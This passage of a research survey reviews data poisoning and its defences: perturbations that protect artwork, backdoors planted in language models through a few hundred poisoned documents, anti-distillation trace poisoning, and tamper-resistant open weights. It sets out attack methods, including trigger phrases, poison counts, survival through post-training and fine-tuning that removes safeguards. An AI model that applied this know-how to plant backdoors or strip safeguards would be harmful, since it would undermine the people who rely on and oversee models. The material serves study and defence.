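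These findings are compatible. *PREEMPT* shows that posting a protected picture on a website doesn't usually ruin the protection, while Zhao and colleagues show that using a different generator often does. Most pictures posted online will face both different editors and the usual effects of sharing, and *DiE-VL* (2026), which proposes a new defence, says that existing defences remain ineffective when one picture has to withstand both.

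### Updates and stronger protections

Hönig and colleagues sent their results to the makers of Glaze before publication, and the makers quickly released version 2.1 with what they called short-term changes against the most effective removal method. They said they were planning a stronger update. They reported that the new version did well in their own tests, but said they couldn't guarantee that they had reproduced the attack exactly. They also wrote that the researchers "perhaps underestimate artists' resilience" and the trouble artists will take to protect their work. The tool's home page, *Protecting Artists from Generative AI*, now offers version 2.2 and lists support for newer graphics cards but no further change in protection.

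Hönig and colleagues found that version 2.0, released after their main study, resisted their methods no better than its predecessor. Version 2.1 was designed specifically to counter those methods, but it could not help pictures already posted online with an older version's protection.

BlurGuard is designed to make protective perturbations harder to remove. Kim and colleagues noticed that existing perturbations put too much of their strength into very fine detail, compared with natural pictures. People can't see this difference, but removal tools can use it to separate the perturbation from the picture. BlurGuard therefore blurs the perturbation by different amounts in different parts of the picture, so that its balance of coarse and fine detail looks natural. The researchers tried a range of removal methods on each protected picture and counted only the result of the most damaging one. On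 one standard measure, BlurGuard kept up to 93% of its effect, compared with 48% for the best earlier method.

That is a large improvement under a demanding test, and it shows that some of the earlier failures came from poor design. It doesn't show whether BlurGuard would survive the later removal methods that Pleimling and Zhao published in 2026. Pleimling and colleagues found some support for the general approach, because a watermark that relied on coarse patterns was the hardest of their six schemes for ordinary generators to erase. But the pattern was concentrated near the edges of the picture, where it was easy to destroy in another way.

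#### Raising the cost for careless users

A protection that a determined person can remove may still hinder someone who doesn't try to remove it. Glaze provided a modest benefit when no one tried to remove it, scoring 30%, where 50% would mean no effect. The Chicago researchers reported much stronger protection in their own tests, but warned from the beginning that a future method might defeat it. They described the tool as a first step that might give artists some protection while slower legal efforts took hold.

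How useful protective perturbations are depends on the opponent. Someone who wants a few pictures in an illustrator's style may give up after one bad result, or may unknowingly remove the protection by asking an ordinary generator to tidy up the source pictures. For a company with billions of pictures, running each one through a generator would be expensive. An accurate detector removes most of that expense, because the company only has to clean or discard the few pictures it flags. The perturbations therefore seem most useful against hobbyists and small operators, and this benefit will shrink as the generators they use get better at redrawing pictures.

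### Costs to the people who use the tools

Perturbations make pictures slightly worse. When the Chicago researchers showed 1,156 artists protected versions of artworks, more than 92% said they were willing to post them instead of the originals. Almost a third were willing even when the visibility limit was four times as high and anyone could see the change. One participant already posted only low-resolution pictures and didn't expect the tool to make much difference. Mist leaves more noticeable marks than Glaze, according to Martin and colleagues, and its developers did less to find out what artists would tolerate.

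These artists weighed visible damage against protection they had reason to think was strong. Later tests found the protection was weaker, so the artists might now choose differently.

False confidence in these tools could do more harm than the loss of quality. The University of Cambridge reported in June 2025 that people had downloaded Glaze and Nightshade almost nine million times in total. Hönig and colleagues call the tools' protection "a false sense of security" and warn that it may lead artists to release work they would otherwise hold back.

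The Chicago team can fairly answer part of this criticism, because it told users on its website, on the download page and in emails that Glaze was not a permanent solution. Download figures don't measure how many people read those warnings, or how many posted something because of the tool. The harm from false confidence is plausible, but none of these experiments measured it.

Artists also can't tell from a general warning whether a particular picture is safe, because protection varies a great deal from one picture to another. *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?* (2026) presents a small program that predicts how well a protected artwork will resist imitation. It is almost as accurate as training an imitation model once and takes a fraction of the computation, so artists could check a picture before posting it. The program can also give stronger perturbations to pictures that are hard to protect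 and weaker ones to the rest, so that more pictures meet a given standard without the changes becoming more visible overall. However, a good score applies only to today's imitation methods, and an artist could easily mistake it for a guarantee.

### What the tests leave unknown about commercial training

None of these experiments took place inside a company training a major commercial generator. Most used versions of Stable Diffusion, often fine-tuned on a few dozen pictures at most. New work still follows this pattern. *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (November 2026) tests its method on 20 faces and 20 artists, with four pictures each, using Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and XL, which date from 2022 and 2023. Using these models makes it easier to compare results with earlier papers, but provides little evidence about the generators people use now.

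A commercial model may use a private encoder, and a perturbation computed against a different encoder may have no effect on it. The company may also filter out the poisoned pictures or give them new captions, which would weaken Nightshade even if nobody there knew about the poison. But a company that trains on fresh web pictures with little filtering could be more vulnerable than expected from the laboratory models.

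The amount of protected material is just as uncertain. Nine million downloads of the tools could mean tens of millions of protected pictures, or far fewer if many people tried a tool only once. The Chicago researchers acknowledged that a model could learn an established artist's style from older, unprotected pictures alone. They were more hopeful about artists who post a lot of new work. In their survey, more than 40% of artists with work already online expected to add at least 25% to it each year.

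Outsiders can't learn much about the effect of perturbations from a finished product's behaviour either. In March 2025, OpenAI released an image model in ChatGPT that could imitate the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio, and later added safeguards that blocked some requests for the styles of living artists. Most of the studio's films came out long before Glaze existed, so the imitations don't show that perturbations fail in commercial training. When a commercial model draws a strange cow, an outsider also can't tell whether poisoned data or an ordinary error caused it.

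A company could find out whether protected pictures damage its model by training the same model twice, once with the pictures and once without, and comparing the results. But a second training run would be very expensive, and a company that discovered damage would have good reason not to tell the people causing it.

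## Experiments on poisoned text and poisoned model outputs

Researchers have trained language models with and without poisoned text and measured the difference, a comparison that is missing for commercial image generators. Their best-known finding is that about 250 documents can plant a backdoor in models of very different sizes. Making a model worse in general is a much bigger task than planting a backdoor, though some activists take the finding to mean that a few hundred documents can spoil a model. Researchers have also tested whether AI companies can poison their own models' answers so that rivals gain less from copying them.

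### The 250-document study

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether it takes more poisoned text to attack a larger model. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (essentially their weights). They used about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the smallest model was trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. For the two smallest sizes, they also tried half and double the usual amount of text.

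The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text to plant a simple backdoor that would make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. They trained each configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

To test the backdoor, the researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger. They compared the continuations by perplexity, which measures how hard a text is to predict and is very high for random words. A rise of more than 50 meant the text had visibly broken down. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. With 100 documents, the backdoor didn't work.

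The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so their share of the largest model's training data was

$$\frac{250\times 1{,}680}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.00016\%$$

For the smallest model the share was 0.0035%, about 22 times as high, yet the backdoor worked about equally well in both.

Earlier researchers assumed that a poisoner must control a fixed share of the data, often 0.1%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of this length, and larger datasets would require more. Few people could write and place that many documents, but one person could write 250. Larger datasets also draw on more of the web, which gives a poisoner more places to put poisoned documents.

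The result fits the formula for collective action, even though that formula uses the group's share of the training data, not a number of documents. If nobody else's text contains the trigger, ξ is zero and the formula guarantees complete success, however small the group's share. But the guarantee holds only if the model has learned what usually follows the trigger, and 100 documents were evidently too few for that.

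Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other models and another backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. The pattern also held when they poisoned fine-tuning data. In one of those tests, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned ones were needed.

### Why a backdoor is not general damage

The people behind Poison Fountain, the service that supplies faulty training data, have used the 250-document result to support their campaign. But that result doesn't show that a few hundred documents make a model less capable. The models produced gibberish only after the trigger, which ordinary users would have no reason to type. Souly and colleagues also gave eight standard tests to a model with the German backdoor, and its scores were within one percentage point of the clean model's.

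A much larger share of poisoned text can also leave a model's general ability unharmed. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the training data, about 600 times the share in the largest model of the earlier study. The largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general tests, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned one. But these documents were coherent prose written to plant a backdoor without other effects, so the result doesn't show what the same amount of deliberately bad text would do.

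*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) addresses general damage directly. It defines the damage as

$$\Delta(\epsilon)=\frac{P_{\text{poisoned}}(\epsilon)}{P_{\text{clean}}}-1$$

Here ε is the poisoned share of the training data, and the two P's are the perplexities of a poisoned and a clean model on ordinary text, where lower perplexity means better prediction. If the clean model scores 10 and the poisoned one 11, the damage is 0.1, or 10%. The damage depends on ε raised to a power that varies with the model's size and how long it has trained.

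As an invented example, suppose that poisoning 1% of the data raised perplexity by 1%. If damage were proportional to the share poisoned, 250 documents among 260 billion tokens would raise perplexity by 0.00016%. If damage were proportional to the square root of the share, the rise would still be only 0.013%. This illustrates why an activist who wants to make a large model generally worse needs to poison a large share of its data. The paper also found that larger models were more sensitive to random poison, so results from small models may understate the damage the same share would do to a large one.

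Poison can also change what a model tells everyone about one subject, without any trigger. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) made models favour one product over another, or get a simple fact wrong, by poisoning 0.1% of their training data, which was 100 million tokens. The attack resembles Nightshade, which aims to spoil an image generator's response to an everyday word. It would suit someone who wanted to spread a particular falsehood, if they could plant that much text.

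Zhang and colleagues suggested that a publisher could still use a gibberish backdoor by including the trigger on its web pages, so that a chatbot that looked up those pages would fail to produce anything useful from them. This would work only if the publisher had planted the backdoor before the model was trained and the chatbot used that model. Anyone who learned the trigger could also disrupt other services built on the same model, including ones that had never copied the publisher's work.

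### Whether backdoors survive further training

Before releasing a model trained on web text, companies put it through post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The text for this stage usually comes from more controlled sources, so someone who poisons web pages needs the backdoor to survive post-training.

The 2024 study gave grounds for that hope, because backdoors that made models output gibberish survived two common kinds of post-training, even when the poison made up only 0.001% of the data. The models were trained on 100 billion tokens, so the poison came to about a million tokens, a little over twice the amount in the later study's 250 documents. But a backdoor meant to make models obey harmful requests did not survive.

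Souly and colleagues got results less favourable to the poisoner. They trained models with the German backdoor to answer German questions in English. In a model poisoned during its initial training, the backdoor almost disappeared. In a commercial model that they had poisoned through fine-tuning, the backdoor's success rate fell below 30%. But this training targeted the planted behaviour, and a company that doesn't know about a backdoor can't target it so precisely.

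Hu and colleagues then tested a more demanding backdoor with realistic post-training. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch and turned them into agents, programs that carry out tasks by issuing commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make an agent run a program chosen by the attacker. After post-training, it failed in all five trials with 250 poisoned documents, which covered all three model sizes.

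With 0.1% poisoned data, the backdoor often survived. Given 32 attempts at each request, the largest agents ran the attacker's program at least once for 92.7% of requests with one kind of trigger and 10.5% with another. On a single attempt, the rates were about 51% and 2%. A backdoor from 2,500 poisoned documents barely survived, working at least once in 32 attempts for 1.4% of requests. A fixed number of documents may therefore be enough to make a model produce gibberish, but the number needed seems to depend on how complicated the behaviour is and on the training that follows.

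Two other studies concern poison in the post-training data itself. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that a later stage of training on clean data, which taught models to prefer some answers over others, deactivated the backdoor at all three model sizes tested. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that clean data can have the opposite effect. A model trained on a mixture of poisoned and clean examples answered in German when a certain name appeared in the request, but a model trained on the poisoned examples alone did not. None of the examples contained a German word, so a filter for German text would have found nothing.

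Adding clean data therefore does not reliably weaken the effect of poisoned data, and whether it helps may depend on what the model learns from it. A company can be more confident when it trains against a known fault than when it adds ordinary examples and hopes they outweigh the bad ones.

#### Larger models

No published experiment of this kind appears to have tested a model with more than 13 billion parameters. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that leading models are much larger and that producing gibberish is far simpler than, say, stealing data. It concludes that the 250-document result makes such poisoning more plausible but does not prove that it would work.

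Larger agents have so far been more vulnerable, which is a disadvantage for the company that owns the model. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, the more effective trigger had a success rate of 13.1% in the smallest agents, 51.9% in the middle size and 92.7% in the largest. They expect the biggest models to be at least as vulnerable, but tested only a sevenfold range of sizes. They also left out a stage that many companies now use, in which the model is trained on extra high-quality text between initial training and post-training.

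#### Getting into the training data

These experiments all began with the poison already in the dataset. On the open web, a crawler must first find a poisoned page, and the page must then pass the curation pipeline. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate how much planted text survives both steps. It concludes that public discussion areas on other people's websites are a possible route into training data, but that anyone judging the threat must estimate how much of the material gets through. If someone posts 250 documents, far fewer could reach training than the 250 used to train the laboratory models.

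### What companies want from poisoned outputs

Companies that sell access to a model face a different copying problem, distillation, in which a copier trains a "student" model on the answers of the company's "teacher" model. Answers are most useful to the copier when they include reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its final answer.

A company, unlike an artist, can change its defence at any time, but the change won't affect answers that a copier has already collected. The company also can't always tell copiers from customers, so a defence that makes its answers worse may make them worse for everyone.

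Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, express this trade-off as two conditions:

$$\mathrm{Acc}(S_{\text{clean}})-\mathrm{Acc}(S_R)>\delta$$

$$\mathrm{Acc}(T)-\mathrm{Acc}(T_R)\le\epsilon$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- Acc is accuracy, the share of test questions that a model answers correctly.
- S_clean is a student trained on the teacher's original answers, and S_R is a student trained on the altered ones.
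- T is the teacher as it normally answers, and T_R is the teacher with its answers altered.
- δ is the smallest loss of student accuracy that would make the defence worthwhile, and ε is the largest loss of teacher accuracy that the company will accept. They are unrelated to the δ and ε in earlier formulas.

Suppose a company sets δ at 20 percentage points and ε at 3. A defence that lowers the student from 60% to 35% and the teacher from 90% to 88% meets both conditions. If it lowered the teacher to 80%, it would fail no matter how far it lowered the student.

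### Antidistillation sampling

A language model writes one token at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the probabilities so that the teacher more often picks tokens that make bad training material.

Leaving aside a setting that controls how random the choice is, the method gives each token w a new weight:

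$$\text{weight}(w)=p(w)\cdot e^{\lambda\Delta(w)}$$

Here p(w) is the token's original probability, and Δ(w) estimates how much training on it would harm a student's performance. The company chooses λ (lambda), which sets the strength of the poison. The teacher then scales the weights to add up to 1 and picks a token as usual.

Suppose only two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 60% and 40%. If λΔ is 0 for the first and 0.7 for the second, their weights become 0.6 and about 0.8. After the weights are scaled to sum to 1, the teacher picks the first token 43% of the time and the second 57%. Both tokens were already plausible, so a single choice may do little harm to the answer, but the bias affects every token in a long trace.

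Measuring Δ directly would require training a student on every possible token. Savani and colleagues use a shortcut that needs only two copies of a stand-in student. They make one copy slightly worse at the task and compare the probabilities that the two copies give each token. A token gets a higher score if the worse copy gives it a higher probability than the other copy does, because training on that token would push a student towards doing worse at the task.

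The company doesn't know which student a copier will use, so the researchers tested the method on a student from a different model family than the stand-in. The teacher still answered 70% of maths questions correctly, while the student was less accurate than it had been before distillation. When the researchers instead made the teacher's choices more random, its accuracy had to fall to 20% before its traces harmed the student as much.

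This is much better than adding randomness, but the teacher's users may still get much less accurate answers. Ma and colleagues found that the same teacher, without protection, scored 88.8% on one of the two maths tests that Savani and colleagues used. Few customers would accept a drop from 88.8% to 70% to protect the company from its rivals.

### Rewriting the trace

Ma and colleagues use a second model to rewrite each trace before the user sees it, leaving the teacher unchanged. The rewritten trace is meant to reach the same answer and remain coherent but be poor training material for a student. The best version of this method kept student accuracy below 20% on both maths tests and cut it by up to 61.3% compared with training on the original traces. Accuracy fell more for more capable students.

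The teacher's measured accuracy rose by about 3% on one test and 22% on the other because the rewriting model corrected some of the teacher's mistakes. The rewriting model had 120 billion parameters and the teacher had only 7 billion. A company that wants to protect its best model has no better one to do the rewriting, so it shouldn't expect the same gain. It would also have to pay for a second model to process every answer.

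The researchers tested whether a copier could adapt by paraphrasing the traces or by giving more weight to their important steps. Both methods made the student even worse. This is a better result than most image protections achieved, but the tests covered only students that learn by imitating traces. Ma and colleagues list other kinds of training as future work.

### Readability and detection

Accuracy doesn't measure whether anyone can follow the reasoning. In *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found cases where antidistillation sampling gave the right answer after incoherent reasoning, which contained meaningless fragments or switched to another language partway through an English problem. They call this "anti-distillation hacking". A defence that does this can meet both of Ma's conditions and still be useless to a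 student who wants to learn the method or an engineer who needs to check it.

Dao and colleagues' alternative is to train a small add-on to the teacher in advance. The training makes the traces harder to imitate while keeping the teacher's choices close to its normal ones. The company can adjust the add-on's strength without retraining it, and doesn't have to run a stand-in student while the teacher answers. They report that imitation was much less successful, and that the modified teacher's accuracy and fluency stayed close to the original's.

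Strange text also makes the tampering noticeable to the copier. *Hiding in Plain Sight* points out that a copier can filter out traces with broken grammar or endless repetition, or ask for new ones. It argues that a good defence should keep the altered traces close to normal ones while doing as much damage as possible against the best training method the copier might choose.

The paper's own method deletes a few influential sentences from each finished trace and leaves the final answer unchanged. The researchers first checked whether students learn to rely on the same sentences as their teacher. They compared each model's five most influential sentences on a scale where 1 means identical lists. After distillation, the overlap rose from 0.33 to 0.41 on maths problems and from 0.23 to 0.31 on general-knowledge questions. The increases were modest, but deleting such sentences did hinder distillation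 in tests with two teachers and four students.

The deleted sentences include plans, checks and expressions of doubt, such as a remark that the model may have made a mistake. Without them, the trace may read smoothly but make the answer look more certain than the full trace would. A user who reads the trace to decide whether to trust the answer could therefore trust it too much.

### Training the student further

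The most serious challenge to these defences is the training a copier does after distillation. Many developers follow distillation with reinforcement learning, in which a model repeatedly attempts problems and training strengthens the behaviour that led to correct answers. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) note in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that earlier evaluations stopped before this stage.

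In one experiment, researchers trained small student models on traces poisoned with three levels of antidistillation sampling, which lowered the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. All three levels hurt the students at first. After reinforcement learning, students from the two lower levels almost caught up with one trained on clean traces. They also did better than a student that had reinforcement learning but no distillation, so the poisoned traces had still helped them.

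Only the strongest poison had a lasting effect, which the researchers attribute to how bad the teacher had become. They think even a 10% loss would probably be too much for a company to impose on its customers. On this evidence, antidistillation sampling cannot meet both of Ma's conditions against a copier who continues training.

Withholding the traces may not be enough either. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google show users summaries of their models' reasoning instead of the full text. Javaheri and colleagues found that student models trained on material derived from such summaries gained about as much, after reinforcement learning, as those trained on full traces. They conclude that a defence will probably fail if it reveals enough to reconstruct the reasoning approximately.

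The student models in these reinforcement-learning tests had at most 3 billion parameters, and it is unclear whether the same training would repair a student trained on rewritten or shortened traces. Reinforcement learning also takes a lot of computing power, so poisoned traces could still hinder someone who can afford only simple distillation, but the rivals that worry large AI companies most can afford both.

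### The decoy tools in Claude Code

At the end of March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its AI programming tool. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*, the release contained nearly 2,000 files, and the company blamed human error in packaging an update. Developers who read the code found an option, labelled as a measure against distillation, to have Anthropic's servers add fake tools to the model's instructions.

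A tool here is an action the model can request, such as opening a file or searching the web. Written definitions list the tools available to it. The decoys were definitions of tools that didn't exist, so someone who recorded Claude Code sessions to train a competing model would collect false examples along with real ones.

The code shows that Anthropic built this option, but no public evidence shows how many sessions contained decoys or whether the decoys made any copied model worse. Anthropic could turn the option on or off, and Axios reported that the code held dozens of such switches for features that looked finished but had not shipped. Developers who studied the code thought a determined copier could easily get around the measure, and publication of the code would have made that even easier.

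Paying customers have reason to object even if the decoys worked. The fake definitions would be added, without the customer's knowledge, to the instructions the model reads while doing the customer's work. The model might try to use a tool that doesn't exist, or have more irrelevant text to read. Customers who keep records of their sessions, perhaps to investigate a mistake, might also have trouble explaining what the model did.

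These harms are possible but unproven, and a model may well ignore tools unrelated to its task. Anthropic could check by running the same programming tasks with and without the decoys, which would also test the second of Ma's conditions. No such comparison appears to be public.

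## Experiments on model weights built to resist or break under misuse

A company that publishes a model's weights can't switch a defence on or off later, the way Anthropic can with its decoy tools. Users can delete any filter that comes with the model, so any lasting protection has to be in the weights themselves.

People use the phrase "booby-trapped weights" for three different things. Tamper-resistant weights keep their safeguards when someone fine-tunes them for harm. Self-destructing weights can be fine-tuned for harm, but they lose so much general ability in the process that the model becomes useless. Malicious model files secretly harm whoever opens or runs them, and they matter mainly because they undermine confidence in the repositories that host models. Researchers publish work on the first two kinds openly, usually with the code.

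In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) show why such protection is needed, reporting that thousands of open-weight text models have been fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards. They also accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard. A developer can at best make harmful fine-tuning too much trouble.

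### The original proposal

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, framed the same goal in economic terms, as making harmful fine-tuning cost so much that a misuser would do as well to start from an untrained model. Their measure is the misuser's best score with the released model minus the best score with a randomly initialised one, given the same data and number of attempts. The developer wants this difference to be zero or less. If the released model reaches 85% and the random one 60%, the misuser gains 25 points from the release.

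Their method simulates misuse by fine-tuning a copy of the model on the harmful task. It then measures how well the copy has learned and adjusts the original so that the next copy will learn less. At the same time, it trains the original on a permitted task so that the model remains useful.

The researchers tried this on a very small language model, using professional biographies. The permitted task was to identify a person's profession, and the blocked task was to identify the person's gender after software had replaced all the pronouns with "they". A simulated misuser tried 50 ways of fine-tuning the blocked model to identify gender, and the best did about as well as fine-tuning a model with random weights. The blocked model could still identify professions. A simpler method without the rehearsals had no apparent effect.

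Despite its name, the self-destructing model stayed intact and was merely bad at learning one task, so it was closer to what researchers now call tamper resistance. Henderson and colleagues left for later work the question of whether honest users could still fine-tune such a model for a range of purposes. They acknowledged that choosing which tasks to block is a value judgement, and suggested that future designs might hide the self-destruct trigger in the model's structure.

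### Simulated attacks during training

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, extended the rehearsal idea to a modern chatbot with 8 billion parameters. Their method, TAR, starts from a model that already has ordinary safeguards and looks for weights θ (theta) that minimise

$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\cdot\mathbb{E}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\cdot L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

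The symbols have these meanings:

- attack(θ) is the model after a simulated round of harmful fine-tuning.
- L_TR is a penalty that is high when the attacked model has become dangerous, and 𝔼 is its average over many simulated attacks.
- L_retain is a penalty for getting worse at ordinary text.
- The two λ's (lambdas) set how much each penalty counts.

The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. Henderson and colleagues had tried to make the attacker's error as large as possible. When the TAR team did this, the error rose sharply in the first few steps of an attack (a step is one small adjustment of the weights) and then fell again, so an attacker who kept going would have recovered. The team got better results by training the model to be as uncertain as possible about hazardous text after an attack. This uncertainty eventually lasted for the full length of the simulated attacks.

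The tests of TAR used multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge without containing it, and on which guessing scores 25%. On the biosecurity questions, the unprotected model scored 70.5%, and models with earlier safeguards recovered to between 61% and 66% after fine-tuning attacks. The TAR model averaged 35.2% over 26 attacks. On the chemistry and cybersecurity questions, it stayed within four points of guessing.

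TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After tampering, requests designed to get around a model's refusals succeeded 63.9% of the time with TAR and 72.5% of the time with an ordinary safety-trained model. Its protection also varied against attacks that differed from the ones simulated in training. The team showed they could patch particular weaknesses, but a patch only helps if it is applied before release, and artists face the same timing problem when they post perturbed pictures.

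### Making harmful training backfire

*Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) presents SEAM, a method meant to ruin a model's general ability if someone fine-tunes it on harmful answers.

It relies on gradients. A gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight, that gives the direction in which changing the weights would raise the model's error fastest. Training moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction. SEAM compares two gradients, g_a for harmful answers and g_b for ordinary ones, by their cosine similarity:

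$$L_{\text{sd}}=\frac{g_a\cdot g_b}{\lVert g_a\rVert\,\lVert g_b\rVert}$$

This is 1 when the gradients point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. SEAM trains the model to make it as low as possible.

Suppose a model has only two weights, and the gradient of its error on harmful answers is (3, 4). A training step that subtracts one hundredth of this gradient changes the weights by (−0.03, −0.04). Multiplying each number in an error's gradient by the matching weight change and adding the results estimates the change in that error. For harmful answers, the estimate is 3 × (−0.03) + 4 × (−0.04) = −0.25, so the model gets better at producing them.

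If the gradient for ordinary text is (4, 3), the same step lowers the ordinary error by 0.24. The similarity between the two gradients is 0.96, and a misuser who trains on harmful answers also slightly improves the model on ordinary text. If SEAM has instead found weights where the ordinary gradient is (−4, −3), the similarity is −0.96 and the step raises the ordinary error by 0.24, so the model loses almost as much ordinary competence as it gains in harmful skill.

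These gradients change as the weights move, so a short attack might end before it did much damage. SEAM therefore has two more terms:

$$L=L_{\text{ul}}+\alpha L_{\text{up}}+\beta L_{\text{sd}}$$

L_ul makes the model initially worse at producing harmful answers, so a misuser needs more steps. L_up trains it to refuse harmful requests and keeps it stable. α and β set the balance. Wang and colleagues removed each term in turn. Without L_up, the model performed close to guessing even before it was attacked. Without L_sd, attacks barely affected its ordinary scores, so the opposed gradients do seem to cause the collapse.

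With all three terms, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 50.8% on four general tests, compared with 51.6% for the original. After the most intensive harmful fine-tuning, its average fell below 30%, which is close to guessing on some of the tests. Models with other defences kept their general ability after the same fine-tuning, and most of them became much more harmful.

The researchers counted a model as compromised if its harmfulness score exceeded 10% while its general score stayed above 30%. No attack in their main series met both conditions, but one elsewhere in the paper narrowly did. When they trained SEAM on half of the harm categories and attacked it with the other half, the mildest attack produced a harmfulness score of 11.7% and left the general score almost unchanged at 49.7%. That harmfulness score is still far below the unprotected model's 27.1%, and stronger attacks in the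 same test made the model collapse as intended. But the result suggests that the trap works less well on kinds of harm its designer didn't include.

### Tests by other researchers

Designers of these defences often report resistance to thousands of steps of fine-tuning, but outside testers find that the best ones withstand only several hundred. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built a common test to settle such differences. They ran nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models and tried 40 variations of each attack on each model. For each combination of attack and model, they kept the most harmful result among attempts that preserved at least 90% of the model's original score on a general test. The harmfulness score ran from 0 to 1, based on how fully and convincingly the model complied with harmful requests.

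All 21 models failed, each with a worst-case score above 0.74. Five of them were versions of one model with published defences. Of these five, TAR did best, lowering the worst case by 0.12. But even before any attack, the TAR model scored about 18% on the general test, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Most of that loss came from wrong answers, and some from answers in the wrong format.

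Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models themselves. One of these, SDD, is meant to degrade a model's answers during harmful fine-tuning, as SEAM is. On two of the models, SDD changed average harmfulness by no more than 0.04. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. The team did not test SEAM, and they mostly used each defence's default settings, which may not have suited every model.

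Results were better against a deliberately weakened attack that used little harmful data. After some adjustment, a defence called Booster cut harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model in this test, though it did almost nothing against the full-strength attack. Tamper resistance may therefore stop someone who makes a single weak attempt.

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found that simple, well-known attacks could get past the safeguards of models protected by TAR or SEAM.

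### Leaving the knowledge out

TAR and SEAM are both meant to keep people from getting at dangerous material that a model has already learned. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues instead tried to keep models from learning it. They filtered documents related to biological threats out of the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter discarded any document containing at least two terms from a list, which removed between 8% and 9% of documents. A less strict version used a second program to keep some of the harmless documents that contained those terms. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

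The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the excluded subjects by training them on relevant scientific papers. The models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid those other safeguards, but the filtered models still lacked the excluded knowledge afterward.

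O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, since anyone able to run a hundred steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. They see the cost of good data as a bigger obstacle. Other researchers had spent over $200,000 making the documents and test questions used in the experiments, and genuinely dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

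Filtering also has limits. A filtered model could still answer questions if the prompt included the relevant text, and a combined attack defeated every defence in the study. Filtering seems to limit specialised knowledge but not willingness to do harm, because a model needs no rare facts to be abusive or to comply with a bad request. Casper and colleagues add that filtering did not work in one attempt on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, so the details of the filter may matter a lot.

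The team also tried something closer to a booby trap, with the developer poisoning its own model. They had another model rewrite the biology papers with false information and mixed the results into the training data, hoping to leave the model misinformed as well as ignorant. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and the false papers often improved the model's scores on the dangerous questions. The researchers suspect that even false biology taught the model enough about the subject to guess well.

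### How much of the resistance comes from filtering

In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues disputed the idea that a model with no information about a subject will resist being trained on it. They argue in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that such a model can still learn the subject almost at once.

The simplest example has a single weight, a, which multiplies the input. The input is always 1 or −1, and the right answer equals the input. If a is 0, the model always outputs 0, so its outputs contain no information about the right answers. The model's error is ½(a − 1)², so the gradient at a = 0 is −1. One training step of size 1 moves a to 1, after which the model is always right.

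The broader argument is that two models with different weights can give identical answers but learn at different speeds. A model that learns slowly may lack knowledge, or its weights may only be in a form that slows training.

Rosati and colleagues tested this on the models from *Deep Ignorance*. They trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on biosecurity questions for 293 steps. They then repeated the test after changing the weights in a way that took little compute and left each model's initial answers the same.

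| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, changed to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, changed to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

The change closed the gap on the training questions and made the unfiltered model look slightly more resistant than the filtered one on new questions. According to the paper's introduction, the original resistance was an artefact of the form of the weights.

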